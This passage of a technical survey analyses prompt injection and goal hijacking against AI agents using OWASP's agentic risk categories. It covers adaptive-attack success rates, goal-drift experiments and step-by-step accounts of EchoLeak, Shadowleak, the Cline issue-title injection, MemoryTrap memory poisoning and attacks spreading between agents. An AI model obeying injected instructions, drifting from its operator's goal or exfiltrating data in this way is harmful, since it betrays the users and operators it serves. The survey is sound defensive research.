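Low success rates can also result from testing only fixed attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of browser agents, started with fixed injections that succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection in response to the agent. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models.

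These results also varied with the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks, and attacks that had to change something in the application succeeded on 8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. So an agent may be fairly good at refusing harmful actions but still pass on an attacker's false information.

An injection can also damage the user's task without achieving what the attacker wanted. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate, 8.4%, but its success at the user's task fell from 75% without an attack to 53% with one. It explicitly refused in only 0.1% of cases, so refusals don't explain the drop. A metric that counts only the attacker's successes would miss most of this harm.

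In the newest results, from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents to attack each target (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The agents worked in eight pairs, shared notes and promising attempts, and had up to 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66 of 100 scenarios. The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted them in one.

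An attack counted as successful if the target's next turn contained a particular tool call, unrelated to the user's task, with almost exactly the right details. In one scenario, an agent that had just booked a tutoring session went on to log someone's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions to test whether a model follows instructions in tool output at all, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. The test did not measure what the agent would have done afterwards, and it may overstate how readily these models would do something obviously harmful. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model.

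Resistance depended heavily on the quality of the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon held out for the first 150 tries in every scenario when older Gemini models ran the attack, but in 87% of scenarios when it attacked itself. A model that resists attacks today may therefore become less resistant even if it stays the same, because attackers will have better models.

Several of these studies found that attacks work better when the attacker's step looks like part of the user's task. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that their strongest attacker was better at making the extra tool call seem necessary to the original task. Jiang and colleagues built their task injections around intermediate steps that linked the user's task to the attacker's. For attacks on private data, Patlan and colleagues report a 17.7% higher success rate when the added steps formed a logical chain from the user's request.

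Attacks that inject a reason for one more step are some of the best support for OWASP's description of T6 as an attack on planning. They leave the agent's task in place and affect how it decides to carry that task out. This differs from a command to ignore all previous instructions, which tells the agent to give up its task and which current models often refuse. The difference matters even when the attack causes only one unwanted action.

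### Studies of goal drift over long tasks

Evidence that agents' goals change comes mainly from research on long tasks, and most of that research involves no attacker. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news articles and emails from investors and staff that contained arguments for the opposite goal but no direct instruction to switch.

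The two goals called for different shares, so the researchers could infer the agent's goal from what it bought. They looked only at behaviour and made no claim about the model's internal workings. Their main measure, the drift score, is the drop in the proportion of the budget spent on suitable shares, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that put 80% into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

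All four models tested drifted from their goals to some degree. When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so some agents almost completely abandoned it. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Firmer instructions, which told the agent that this was its only goal, reduced drift considerably. With these instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

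Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a slightly different score:

drift = ½ − ½ × (A − M) ÷ T

A is the money in shares that suit the goal, M is the money in other shares and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested the whole budget, the score is the fraction in those other shares. The score can also fall again if the agent corrects itself, which was harder to see with the earlier cumulative score.

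Under the same kind of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, typically seemed to recognise the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the settings.

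A record of past actions can thus change what an agent does even when arguments do not. In Patlan and colleagues' notation, the history h changes while the user's request and the operator's instructions stay the same. An attacker who could plant such a record might get a similar result, although Menon and colleagues did not test that.

They tested whether models followed the operator's goal when a user message directly contradicted it. Qwen3-235B did comparatively well on this test but drifted easily from its goal in other settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on the test without its reasoning mode, yet it drifted less than Qwen3-235B in several of those other settings. Training a model to rank its instructions correctly may therefore not be enough to keep it following its goal through a long task.

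These experiments measure a changed goal more directly than the injection tests do, but they are an imperfect guide to goal hijacking. The pressure came through messages that the agent had some reason to take seriously. A fund manager, for example, should not ignore all investors. The objective drifting tests in *AgentLAB* come closer to goal hijacking because the text was hostile and arrived through web pages. They are also older than the latest injection tests and cover no models released since February 2026.

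### Repeated exposure

An agent that reads many hostile texts gives attackers many chances. If each of n texts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 50, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. It passes 50% at 69 texts. Even at p = 0.1%, it reaches about 63% after 1,000 texts.

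Here n counts only texts that contain an attack. If one email in a hundred contained one, the office assistant would have to read about 5,000 emails before the chance of a successful attack reached 39%. An attacker who can send as many emails as they like could reach that chance much sooner.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Some attacks almost always work on a given model and others almost never do, so repeating a failed attack may not help much. If half of all attacks work 2% of the time and the other half never work, the average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times has about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once, and more attempts can never raise that chance above 50%.

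In two sets of tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate of prompt injection, but by less than independent attempts would have. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have given about 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. When CAISI repeated five injected tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

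Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. In *BrowseSafe++*, the results differed from the formula in both directions, enough to reverse which of two models looked more vulnerable. The original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5, which would give 73% after 64 independent attempts, but the actual figure was 31%. Against GPT-5.5, the original rate of 0.49% would give 27%, but the actual figure was 65%.

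Text that an agent reads during a task stays in its input, so one successful attack can make the next more likely to succeed. After getting the first invoice approved, Howe submitted another, $1,500 over the limit. The agent refused it, then approved it when Howe mentioned the earlier approval.

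## How a hijacked agent uses its tools and permissions

A changed goal causes harm only when the agent acts on it, usually with tools its operator has given it. Each tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. An attacker who has redirected the agent can influence which tool it picks, what it writes in the arguments and what it does with the result.

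### From a changed goal to harmful tool calls

An agent with more tools than its task needs gives an attacker more ways to misuse it. Mukherjee and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, an early draft of OWASP's entry on tool misuse (ASI02), gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. When a reviewer asked whether this was just a classic permissions problem, the reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but also one of the biggest issues with tool use, which was why it came first among the draft's examples.

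An agent can do damage with a permitted tool if the arguments are wrong. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker manipulates a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one. A rule that only lists permitted tools would allow this call, because the system is meant to book seats.

*OWASP ASI02*, a guide by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues from the vendor Galileo, describes a similar case. A customer's administrator tells a subscription agent that the company has just renewed its contract, then asks for an unlimited plan and 500 more seats. The agent checks that the account exists and provides everything, though the customer never bought that plan. The agent has misused a tool, but its goal is still to handle subscriptions.

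Agents can also combine several harmless calls into a harmful sequence, which is known as tool chaining. In Mukherjee and Goodman's example, an agent reads a database, exports the result as a file and emails the file to an outside address. A company may have good reasons to allow each action but forbid the combination. OWASP considers such attacks hard to detect because the agent stays within its permissions and each action seems legitimate.

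That is mainly a problem for checks that look at one call at a time. A check that knew the file had come from a customer database might well stop the email. But some chains of calls never leave the company, so a check for outside recipients would not catch them. In another example from Bhavsar and colleagues, an attacker poses as a new manager at a bank and asks an agent to put the holdings of all the bank's richest clients in a shared table, supposedly to build a dashboard. The agent has permission to query the client database and write to the table, and the attacker then reads the table with ordinary reporting software.

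Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes a hijacked agent as a system "working as designed" while taking steps that a human would be unlikely to approve. It attributes the problem to unclear boundaries, overly broad permissions and loose control of tools. People choose all three when they set up the agent, so the model's susceptibility to injection is only part of the cause.

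### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without the program's legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. The office assistant can read the employee's mailbox because it works for the employee. The stranger who sent the email can't read the mailbox, but doesn't need a password to get the assistant to read it and send out what it finds.

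OWASP's threat guide defines the term more narrowly, as a case where the agent "has higher privileges than the user" and someone tricks it into unauthorised actions on the user's behalf. The guide's example is an agent that can query a database but doesn't properly check the user's input and credentials. An attacker with limited access gets it to run queries they couldn't run directly. OWASP recommends limiting the agent's access when it acts for a user, and checking that whoever submitted the prompt is allowed to take the requested action.

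This check works well if the attacker is the user, but much less well against indirect injection, where the prompt comes from an employee who is authorised to read and send those emails. An agent with the same permissions as its user can still be a confused deputy if it follows instructions in a stranger's message. To catch that, the software would have to identify whose text led to the action. OWASP recognises this difficulty, saying that the vulnerability typically occurs when an agent cannot tell legitimate requests from injected instructions.

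Sotiropoulos puts the confused deputy under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). In the example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, a credential that lets software act on an account. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker sends the second agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. The second agent was never supposed to have this access, whereas the assistant in EchoLeak, OWASP's main example of goal hijack, had only the access it was meant to have.

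### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal some of that data by sending an email.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

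Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker with no account at the company and no way to query Copilot directly. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asks Copilot for sensitive information. Copilot reads the attacker's email along with the material it needs for its answer.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains the sensitive data.
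4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the data to the attacker as part of the address.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to open an attachment or click a link. The employee does have to use Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral assume happens at least occasionally.

Copilot already had a classifier that looked for prompt injections, a filter that removed certain content, such as external links, from answers, and a browser policy that blocked material from unapproved domains. Reddy and Gujral found that the attack evaded the classifier and got around the link filter. The browser policy didn't stop it either.

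The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context window, which could include material from any email or file the employee could access. OWASP's threat guide describes almost the same route in its discussion of tool chaining, where an agent retrieves sensitive data and embeds it in a response the user sees, bypassing restrictions on the individual tools.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe a leak of information over a network that requires no privileges or user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service, so customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot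 ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. However, EchoLeak shows that researchers could get past the defences of a major commercial product.

### Whether EchoLeak hijacked a goal

Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack, but Microsoft and Aim Labs described it without referring to a goal. Microsoft called it "AI command injection" in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, and Aim Labs used the term "LLM Scope Violation".

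Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, considered it an extended variant of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. In each, the attacker's instructions get a model to find private data and put it in a link. Willison expects this wherever a system has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, three conditions that a system can meet without making plans.

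Calling EchoLeak a goal hijack depends on ASI01's broad definition, which includes changes to an agent's choice of tasks and its decisions. Copilot was supposed to answer the employee, and the attacker redirected it in that broad sense by getting it to collect data as well.

EchoLeak was clearly an indirect prompt injection that abused Copilot's access to data, but it is a weak example of goal manipulation (T6), which the threat guide describes as an attack on an agent's planning. The attack fits into one question and one answer. Copilot looked up information and wrote a reply, as it would for any question, so there was no plan beyond that for the attacker to change. The browser, not Copilot, sent the data out when it tried to load an image.

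The office assistant example comes from a slide that Sotiropoulos labels an "EchoLeak Variant". In the variant, the agent itself sends the emails out, so "goal hijack" is a natural description: the agent takes a new action for a new purpose. The real EchoLeak attack, which Aim Labs disclosed, did not require Copilot to send an email.

A later attack called Shadowleak would have been a better real example. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, a research agent connected to Gmail and the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a crafted email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit the attacker's web address with that data included in the address. The agent carried out both steps itself. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

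Shadowleak could also be harder to notice than EchoLeak, because the agent sent the outgoing request from the provider's servers instead of the employee's browser sending it. A company monitoring its own browsers and computers might not have seen the request.

### The Cline compromise

In early 2026, an attack on the AI coding tool Cline reached users. Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, summarises security researcher Adnan Khan's account of the flaw behind it. Cline's developers had set up Claude Code as an agent to sort issues, such as bug reports, in the project's public GitHub repository. The agent could run shell commands and write files. It started whenever anyone opened an issue, and its prompt included the issue's title.

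An attacker could therefore put an instruction in the title. Khan's example looked like an error message and told the agent to install a "helper" tool before continuing. This is another injection that makes the attacker's step seem necessary to the original task. Because the agent had shell access, the attacker could make it run any command.

The next steps relied on weaknesses in the project's automation. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names two, cache poisoning and poorly designed credentials. Automated jobs often save files in a shared cache to avoid downloading them again. In cache poisoning, an attacker replaces some of those files with tampered ones, and a job with greater access may later load them. Snyk notes that all these weaknesses were already well understood and that what stood out was their combination.

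SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, citing Cline's security advisory, reports that someone obtained a token for publishing Cline on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and used it to release version 2.3.0 on 17 February. A script in that version silently installed another package, which Snyk identifies as an AI agent called OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours, and every developer who updated Cline in that time also got OpenClaw.

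According to SafeDep, the advisory confirms that someone had gained access to a publishing token, while the information about the prompt injection flaw comes from Khan's investigation. Snyk concludes that the attacker exploited this flaw, as does *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which adds that Cline had known about it since 1 January through a private report from Khan.

The two accounts differ slightly on timing. Snyk says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan published it on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says the attacker found and used Khan's test attack before Khan had meant to publish it. Both could be true if the attacker stole the token before 9 February and used it on 17 February.

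Cline is a clearer case of a changed task than EchoLeak. The agent was supposed to sort issues, and installing software from a stranger has nothing to do with that. But the agent's part in the attack may have been very short. Once it had run one command, the attacker's own code could carry out the many remaining steps, whatever the agent's goal or plan.

### Which OWASP entry fits each step

The table applies OWASP's definitions to the two attacks. The last column gives other labels that are also reasonable.

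| Step | Best fit | Also reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **EchoLeak** | | |
| Copilot follows instructions in the attacker's email | ASI01, goal hijack | None of ASI02 to ASI05 |
| Copilot collects private data for the attacker | ASI02, tool misuse | ASI01 |
| Copilot puts the data in an image address | ASI02 | ASI01 |
| The browser tries to load the image | None of ASI01 to ASI05 | "Improper Output Handling" in the LLM top ten |
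| **Cline** | | |
| The agent follows the instruction in the issue title | ASI01 | None of ASI02 to ASI05 |
| The agent runs the install command | ASI02 | ASI05, code execution |
| The attacker's code runs | ASI05 | ASI04, supply chain |
| Tampered files give the attacker access to a publishing token | ASI04 | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
| The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | ASI03 | ASI04 |
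| Developers install version 2.3.0 | ASI04 | ASI05 |

The ASI03 label fits the stolen token only loosely. ASI03 mainly concerns agents that gain or pass on access, but an outside attacker used this token.

OWASP's clearest rule separates ASI02 from ASI03. Bhavsar and colleagues report that ASI02 covers an agent that "operates within its authorized privileges" but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. By that rule, EchoLeak belongs under ASI02 because Copilot had permission to read the data, while the leaked GitHub token in Sotiropoulos's example belongs under ASI03.

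The confused deputy is harder to classify, because it can occur with or without excess permissions. OWASP's contributors discussed this when they reviewed Mukherjee and Goodman's draft, which listed a case where one agent convinces another to carry out a privileged task. One reviewer thought this was an identity problem and belonged under ASI03. The test proposed in reply depends on how the first agent convinces the second. If it pretends to be someone else, for example with a fake token, the case is identity abuse. If it only persuades the second agent to do something that agent already has permission to do, the case is tool misuse. If it does both, identity abuse takes precedence, provided the false identity made the misuse possible.

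This test is useful, although it comes from a discussion of a draft and not from the published entry. If the choice is between ASI02 and ASI03, the test would place the attack on Cline, which used an issue title to manipulate the agent, under ASI02 (tool misuse). It would also place EchoLeak there, even though Copilot was a confused deputy in the general sense.

The draft also proposed a rule for separating supply chain attacks (ASI04) from tool misuse (ASI02). A case is a supply chain attack if the tool itself is poisoned, fake or malicious, and tool misuse if the agent uses a trustworthy tool unsafely. The published list seems to separate the two less strictly. Bhavsar and colleagues attribute seven attack patterns to OWASP's ASI02, including tools with tampered descriptions and malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones, both of which the draft rule would put under ASI04.

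In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI04, an attacker supplies crafted metadata or parameters that make a GitHub tool return text suggesting further actions. The agent treats this text as guidance and carries out the actions with its own credentials. If the tool is genuine and only its output is hostile, ASI01 fits the example at least as well as ASI04.

OWASP has also put the same incident in two categories. In 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the code of Amazon's Q coding assistant that told the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in an update, but it failed to run as intended. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this as their example of tool misuse (ASI02), which describes what the prompt told the agent to do. The threat guide, revised the same month, lists it under supply chain attacks (T17), which describes how the prompt reached users.

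Code execution overlaps with tool misuse because a shell is a tool for running commands. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI05, the agent Auto-GPT reads a web page that tells it to download and run a script "to continue testing". The agent runs the script, and the attacker's commands then break out of the container meant to isolate them. The Cline attack began similarly.

Yet the threat guide lists a very similar attack under tool misuse (T2), in which a prompt injection changes the agent's goal and leads it to misuse a shell to run a malicious command. ASI01, ASI02 and ASI05 each describe part of this attack. A sensible dividing line would be when the attacker's code starts running. Until then, the agent is choosing how to use a tool, but afterward the attacker can do anything the computer allows, including things the agent has no tool for.

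When an attacker redirects an agent to misuse its tools, both ASI01 and ASI02 apply. OWASP applies both labels to EchoLeak, along with memory and context poisoning (ASI06).

Each label can also apply without the other. The subscription agent that gave away 500 seats misused its tool while doing its normal job, so only ASI02 fits. If an injected instruction makes the office assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, only ASI01 fits, because the attacker has changed the assistant's goal without any harmful tool call.

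## How an injection persists in memory and spreads between agents

Most of the attacks described so far affect one agent during one task. An agent with memory can carry the attacker's text, or a summary of it, into later tasks. An agent that works with others can also pass the text to agents that never read the original.

### The route into memory

Suppose the office assistant keeps notes on the employee's projects. A supplier sends a document saying that an outside consultant should receive a copy of every progress report. This is false, and the consultant is the attacker. The employee asks for a summary. The assistant writes an accurate one, but also saves a note that progress reports go to the consultant. A week later, the employee asks it to send a report to the project team. The software searches the saved notes for relevant ones and adds this note to the model's input.

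By then, the note no longer looks like something a supplier wrote, because the assistant put it in its own words. Unless the software recorded the source, nothing in the input links the note to an outside document. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text comes from largely by its style, so a model may trust such a note more than it would have trusted the document. That is an inference from their work on role labels, and they did not measure the effect in stored notes.

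An attacker's text can be in any of three places, which differ in how long the effect lasts and whom it reaches.

| Place | How the text gets in | What it can affect | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one task | The agent reads it or a user types it | The rest of that task | The task ends, or the text drops out of the context window |
| Long-term memory | The agent or its software saves a fact, an instruction or a summary | Later tasks that retrieve the entry | Someone corrects or deletes the entry, or it expires |
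| Shared document store | Someone uploads a file, or software collects it from a website or mailbox | Any user or agent whose question retrieves it | Someone removes the document and whatever agents saved from it |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. OWASP's *ASI06*, an early draft of its entry on memory and context poisoning, describes several ways to corrupt such a store. An attacker might put false information in an online wiki that the software copies, send an email that ends up in the collection, or upload a malicious file as an ordinary user. The attacker needs to break into the database only to change it directly.

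Injected text can move between the three places. According to a post on DEV Community, a user who reloads a poisoned conversation brings all of its context back into the agent. The attacker's text starts in the context of one task, becomes stored data when the software saves the conversation, and enters the context of another task when the user reloads it.

### What OWASP counts as memory poisoning

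In its threat guide, OWASP defines memory poisoning (T1) as exploiting an agent's short-term or long-term memory to introduce malicious or false data. Such data can change the agent's decisions or lead to unauthorised operations. An attacker can use direct prompt injection to poison a memory that belongs to a single user, and when users share a memory, one user can affect the others.

In the first of the guide's four scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. The attacker can then book them without paying. According to OWASP's draft, the agent stores past customer interactions, so the false price gradually builds up in its memory and the agent later accepts it as valid.

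Unlike in the earlier examples, the attacker doesn't need to give the agent an instruction. A false price is data, and the agent treats it as such, so even a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would be vulnerable. The agent's goal doesn't change either, since it is still trying to book flights at what it treats as the correct price. An agent that looked up each fare in the company's price list would be much harder to fool this way.

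In the second scenario, an attacker spreads requests for higher privileges over several sessions. According to the draft, the attacker could start with minor requests, which the system rejects, and continue until those rejections have dropped out of the system's context. The system would then become more willing to grant access and eventually make the attacker an administrator. This attack relies on the agent forgetting, and the attacker may not have stored anything false, so "poisoning" is an odd name for it.

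The other two scenarios are closer to the first. In one, an attacker gradually teaches a security system to classify malicious activity as normal. In the other, an attacker puts a false refund policy into memory that several customer service agents share. The company loses money and gets into disputes with customers, even though most of the agents never dealt with the attacker.

OWASP considers memory poisoning (T1) broader than the LLM top ten's 2025 entry on data and model poisoning, because the attacker changes memory while the agent is in use. Sotiropoulos warns that when developers adapt an agent through its memory instead of training the model further, the risks of that training move from a controlled process to a system already in use. An attacker may be able to poison the memory just by talking to the agent or sending it a document, whereas poisoning a training set requires access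 to the data before training.

Besides false facts, the ASI06 draft covers hidden instructions that stay inactive until someone enters a trigger phrase, which would make the attack hard to find by testing the agent on ordinary requests. It also covers "cognitive drift", where an agent's stored picture of the world slowly becomes inaccurate without an attacker. The causes include errors in summaries, outdated entries, and agents that confirm each other's mistakes.

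The published entry seems to focus more on attackers. LatticeFlow AI describes ASI06 as adversaries corrupting an agent's stored context or adding malicious data to it. *OWASP ASI06*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, attributes memory drift to "repeated small taints". The narrower definition makes sense for a security list, but a team that finds a false entry in an agent's memory may not be able to tell whether an attacker planted it or the agent wrote a bad summary.

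OWASP gives no test results for the four scenarios in T1. The draft lists three references, including *PoisonedRAG*, on corrupting document stores, and *AgentPoison*, on attacking agents through memory, but gives no success rates from any of them. The scenarios are plausible, but they don't show how many repetitions it would take to convince a real booking agent that a flight is free.

### Demonstrations on Gemini and Claude Code

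Sotiropoulos's example of ASI06 is an attack on the long-term memory of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The attacker gives Gemini text designed to enter that memory, where it changes facts and instructions Gemini retrieves in future tasks. Weeks later, Gemini gives incorrect answers and behaves in ways the attacker influenced.

The delay distinguishes this attack from an ordinary injection. The user may have closed the conversation and forgotten the original text long before anything goes wrong. Sotiropoulos doesn't say how the attacker delivered the text or how often the attack worked, so the example is better evidence that memory can carry an attack than of how likely one is to succeed.

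OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that the author's team at Cisco found and named. The attack starts during routine work, when a developer copies a project's code from a repository and asks Claude Code for help. The agent notices that some npm packages are missing and suggests installing them, and the developer approves.

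The malicious content then spreads from the project folder to the agent's persistent memory and its global settings for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work. Through the memory, it also influences the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model trusts highly. By approving one installation, the developer could therefore change how the agent behaves in other projects and later sessions, even after restarting the computer.

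After Cisco reported the flaw, Claude Code version 2.1.50 stopped including user memories in the system prompt. OWASP's co-lead calls this the right fix for the attack path Cisco had found. The change reduces the authority of a poisoned memory, but a poisoned hook would be a separate problem because a hook runs regardless of how much authority the model gives it.

The co-lead says that MemoryTrap "maps so clearly to ASI06", which is right for its lasting effect but less clearly so for its first step. Installing an npm package can run code, so the package may have changed the memory files directly rather than by getting the model to change them. In that case the attack began as a malicious component (ASI04) or unexpected code execution (ASI05), much like the attack on Cline's users, and became memory poisoning when Claude Code read the changed files.

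The two demonstrations suggest different ways to poison a memory. In the Gemini attack, the attacker has to write text that the assistant will save. In MemoryTrap, the developer has to approve an installation, but after that the attacker may not need the model to judge the text worth remembering.

### How long a poisoned memory matters

For a poisoned memory to cause harm, the agent must save the attacker's text, retrieve it in a later task and act on it. Let w be the chance that the agent saves the text, r the chance that a given later task retrieves it, and q the chance that the agent acts on it once retrieved. If the later tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in m tasks is

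w × [1 − (1 − r × q)^m]

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 20%, r is 10% and q is 50%. If the text is in memory, each later task has a 5% chance of leading to a harmful action. Over 60 tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action is 20% × 95%, or about 19%. If the software deletes the entry after 10 tasks, the chance is 20% × 40%, or about 8%.

The attacker has to get the text into memory only once, while an attacker who relies on the agent reading new emails has to keep sending them. But however many tasks follow, the attack's total chance of success can't exceed w, the chance that the text is saved.

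The effect fades if the entry expires, if someone corrects it, or if the agent moves on to subjects for which it no longer retrieves the entry. The travel-booking attacker tries to prevent this by repeating the false price, which creates more entries to retrieve. An agent can also add such entries without the attacker's help. If it uses a false note to write a report and then saves the report, it has two entries that appear to confirm each other. LatticeFlow AI calls this "self-reinforcing contamination". Deleting the original note would leave the report in place.

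An agent's responses to a poisoned note probably aren't independent of each other, and the same was true of repeated injections. If an agent acts on the note when it sends one progress report, it will probably do so again when it sends the next. The note about the consultant could therefore affect every report on that project but nothing else.

### How one agent's output becomes another's instruction

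When several agents work together, a coordinating agent often divides up the work and collects the results. Suppose one agent reads web pages and reports to a coordinator, which can send emails. A hostile page contains an instruction that the coordinator must email the customer list to an outside address "to verify the results". The web-reading agent cannot send email, but if it includes the instruction in its report, the coordinator may carry it out, and the attacker will have used an agent that seemed fairly harmless to reach one that can send email.

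OWASP covers attacks on these exchanges as agent communication poisoning (T12), in which an attacker manipulates the channels between agents to spread false information or influence their decisions. In one scenario, misleading messages gradually steer a group of agents towards the wrong objectives. In another, forged messages make it look as if the agents have reached a consensus. In other scenarios, the attacker disrupts the agents' work without changing their objectives, for example by delaying messages to make the system less efficient, or by creating artificial disagreements so that the agents can't solve problems together.

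The matching entry in the agentic top ten is insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07). Sotiropoulos gives an example using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. An attacker registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's descriptor, the record other agents use to learn what it is and what it can do. The other agents accept the fake and send it messages about their joint work. The attacker can then intercept or change instructions that carry special privileges.

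In this example, the attacker deceives the other agents about who is sending and receiving the messages. If each agent had to prove its identity, the copied descriptor would be useless. The coordinator's problem is different, because the report did come from the web-reading agent and nobody changed it on the way. A digital signature would confirm both facts but would not remove the attacker's request.

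ASI07 may cover the second case too. LatticeFlow AI's description of it includes a lack of "semantic validation", meaning that nobody checks the request a message contains. But under ASI01, Sotiropoulos lists output from other agents as a place where attackers hide new goals. The coordinator's mistake fits ASI01 better, since the attacker has redirected it with text in its input. ASI07 is most useful for forged, altered or replayed messages, which can cause harm even when every model follows its real instructions.

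Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages if they read the same memory, as in the refund scenario. The ASI06 draft describes how an outsider might discover a shared memory by using several accounts or devices and checking whether words from one conversation appear in the replies to another. Anything the attacker then types in an ordinary chat may influence other people's sessions. The result could be much worse than a wrong answer if one of those sessions belongs to an agent that writes code or calls tools.

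### When an attack spreads further

For an injection to keep spreading, the attacker's text has to make each agent pass it on, rather than just make one agent send a single email. OWASP calls this an "infectious backdoor" in its threat guide's entry on rogue agents (T13). In its scenario, a compromised agent in a financial system includes malicious logic in its output, and other agents that use the output take in that logic. Eventually the attacker can influence transaction approvals across the whole system.

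Whether this happens depends on the number of agents that receive each message and on how often they pass the attacker's text on. If each affected agent sends its output to k new agents, and each of those both accepts the text and passes it on with probability s, the expected number of newly affected agents after n rounds is

(k × s)^n

With three recipients and a 20% chance for each, k × s is 0.6. The attack tends to die out, affecting an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. At a 50% chance, k × s is 1.5, and the fifth round alone adds between seven and eight agents on average. These values are made up, and the formula assumes there are always new agents to reach, whereas a company with six agents would run out quickly. Even so, the formula shows why a modest increase in the number of connections can turn a contained attack into one that keeps growing.

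A false claim can spread more easily than an instruction. An agent might refuse to copy a strange command into its report, but its job usually includes passing on information. If it accepts a false claim that a flight is free or that a refund policy has changed, it will repeat the claim to other agents without being told to.

OWASP calls one version of this a cascading hallucination attack (T5). In the guide's example, one agent misclassifies a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and later agents act on that judgement. A single agent can also compound an error by storing a false claim and later retrieving it to support another. In one scenario, an attacker gives a medical agent a false treatment guideline, and the agent's recommendations become increasingly dangerous as it builds on the error.

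Cascading failures (ASI08) are broader, because the first fault can be malicious or accidental. In Sotiropoulos's example, one of a group of agents defending a computer network misinterprets normal traffic as the start of a coordinated attack, either through its own error or because someone injected a false alert. The next agents treat the alert as authoritative and automatically isolate parts of the network and shut down services, causing an outage even though nobody has attacked those services.

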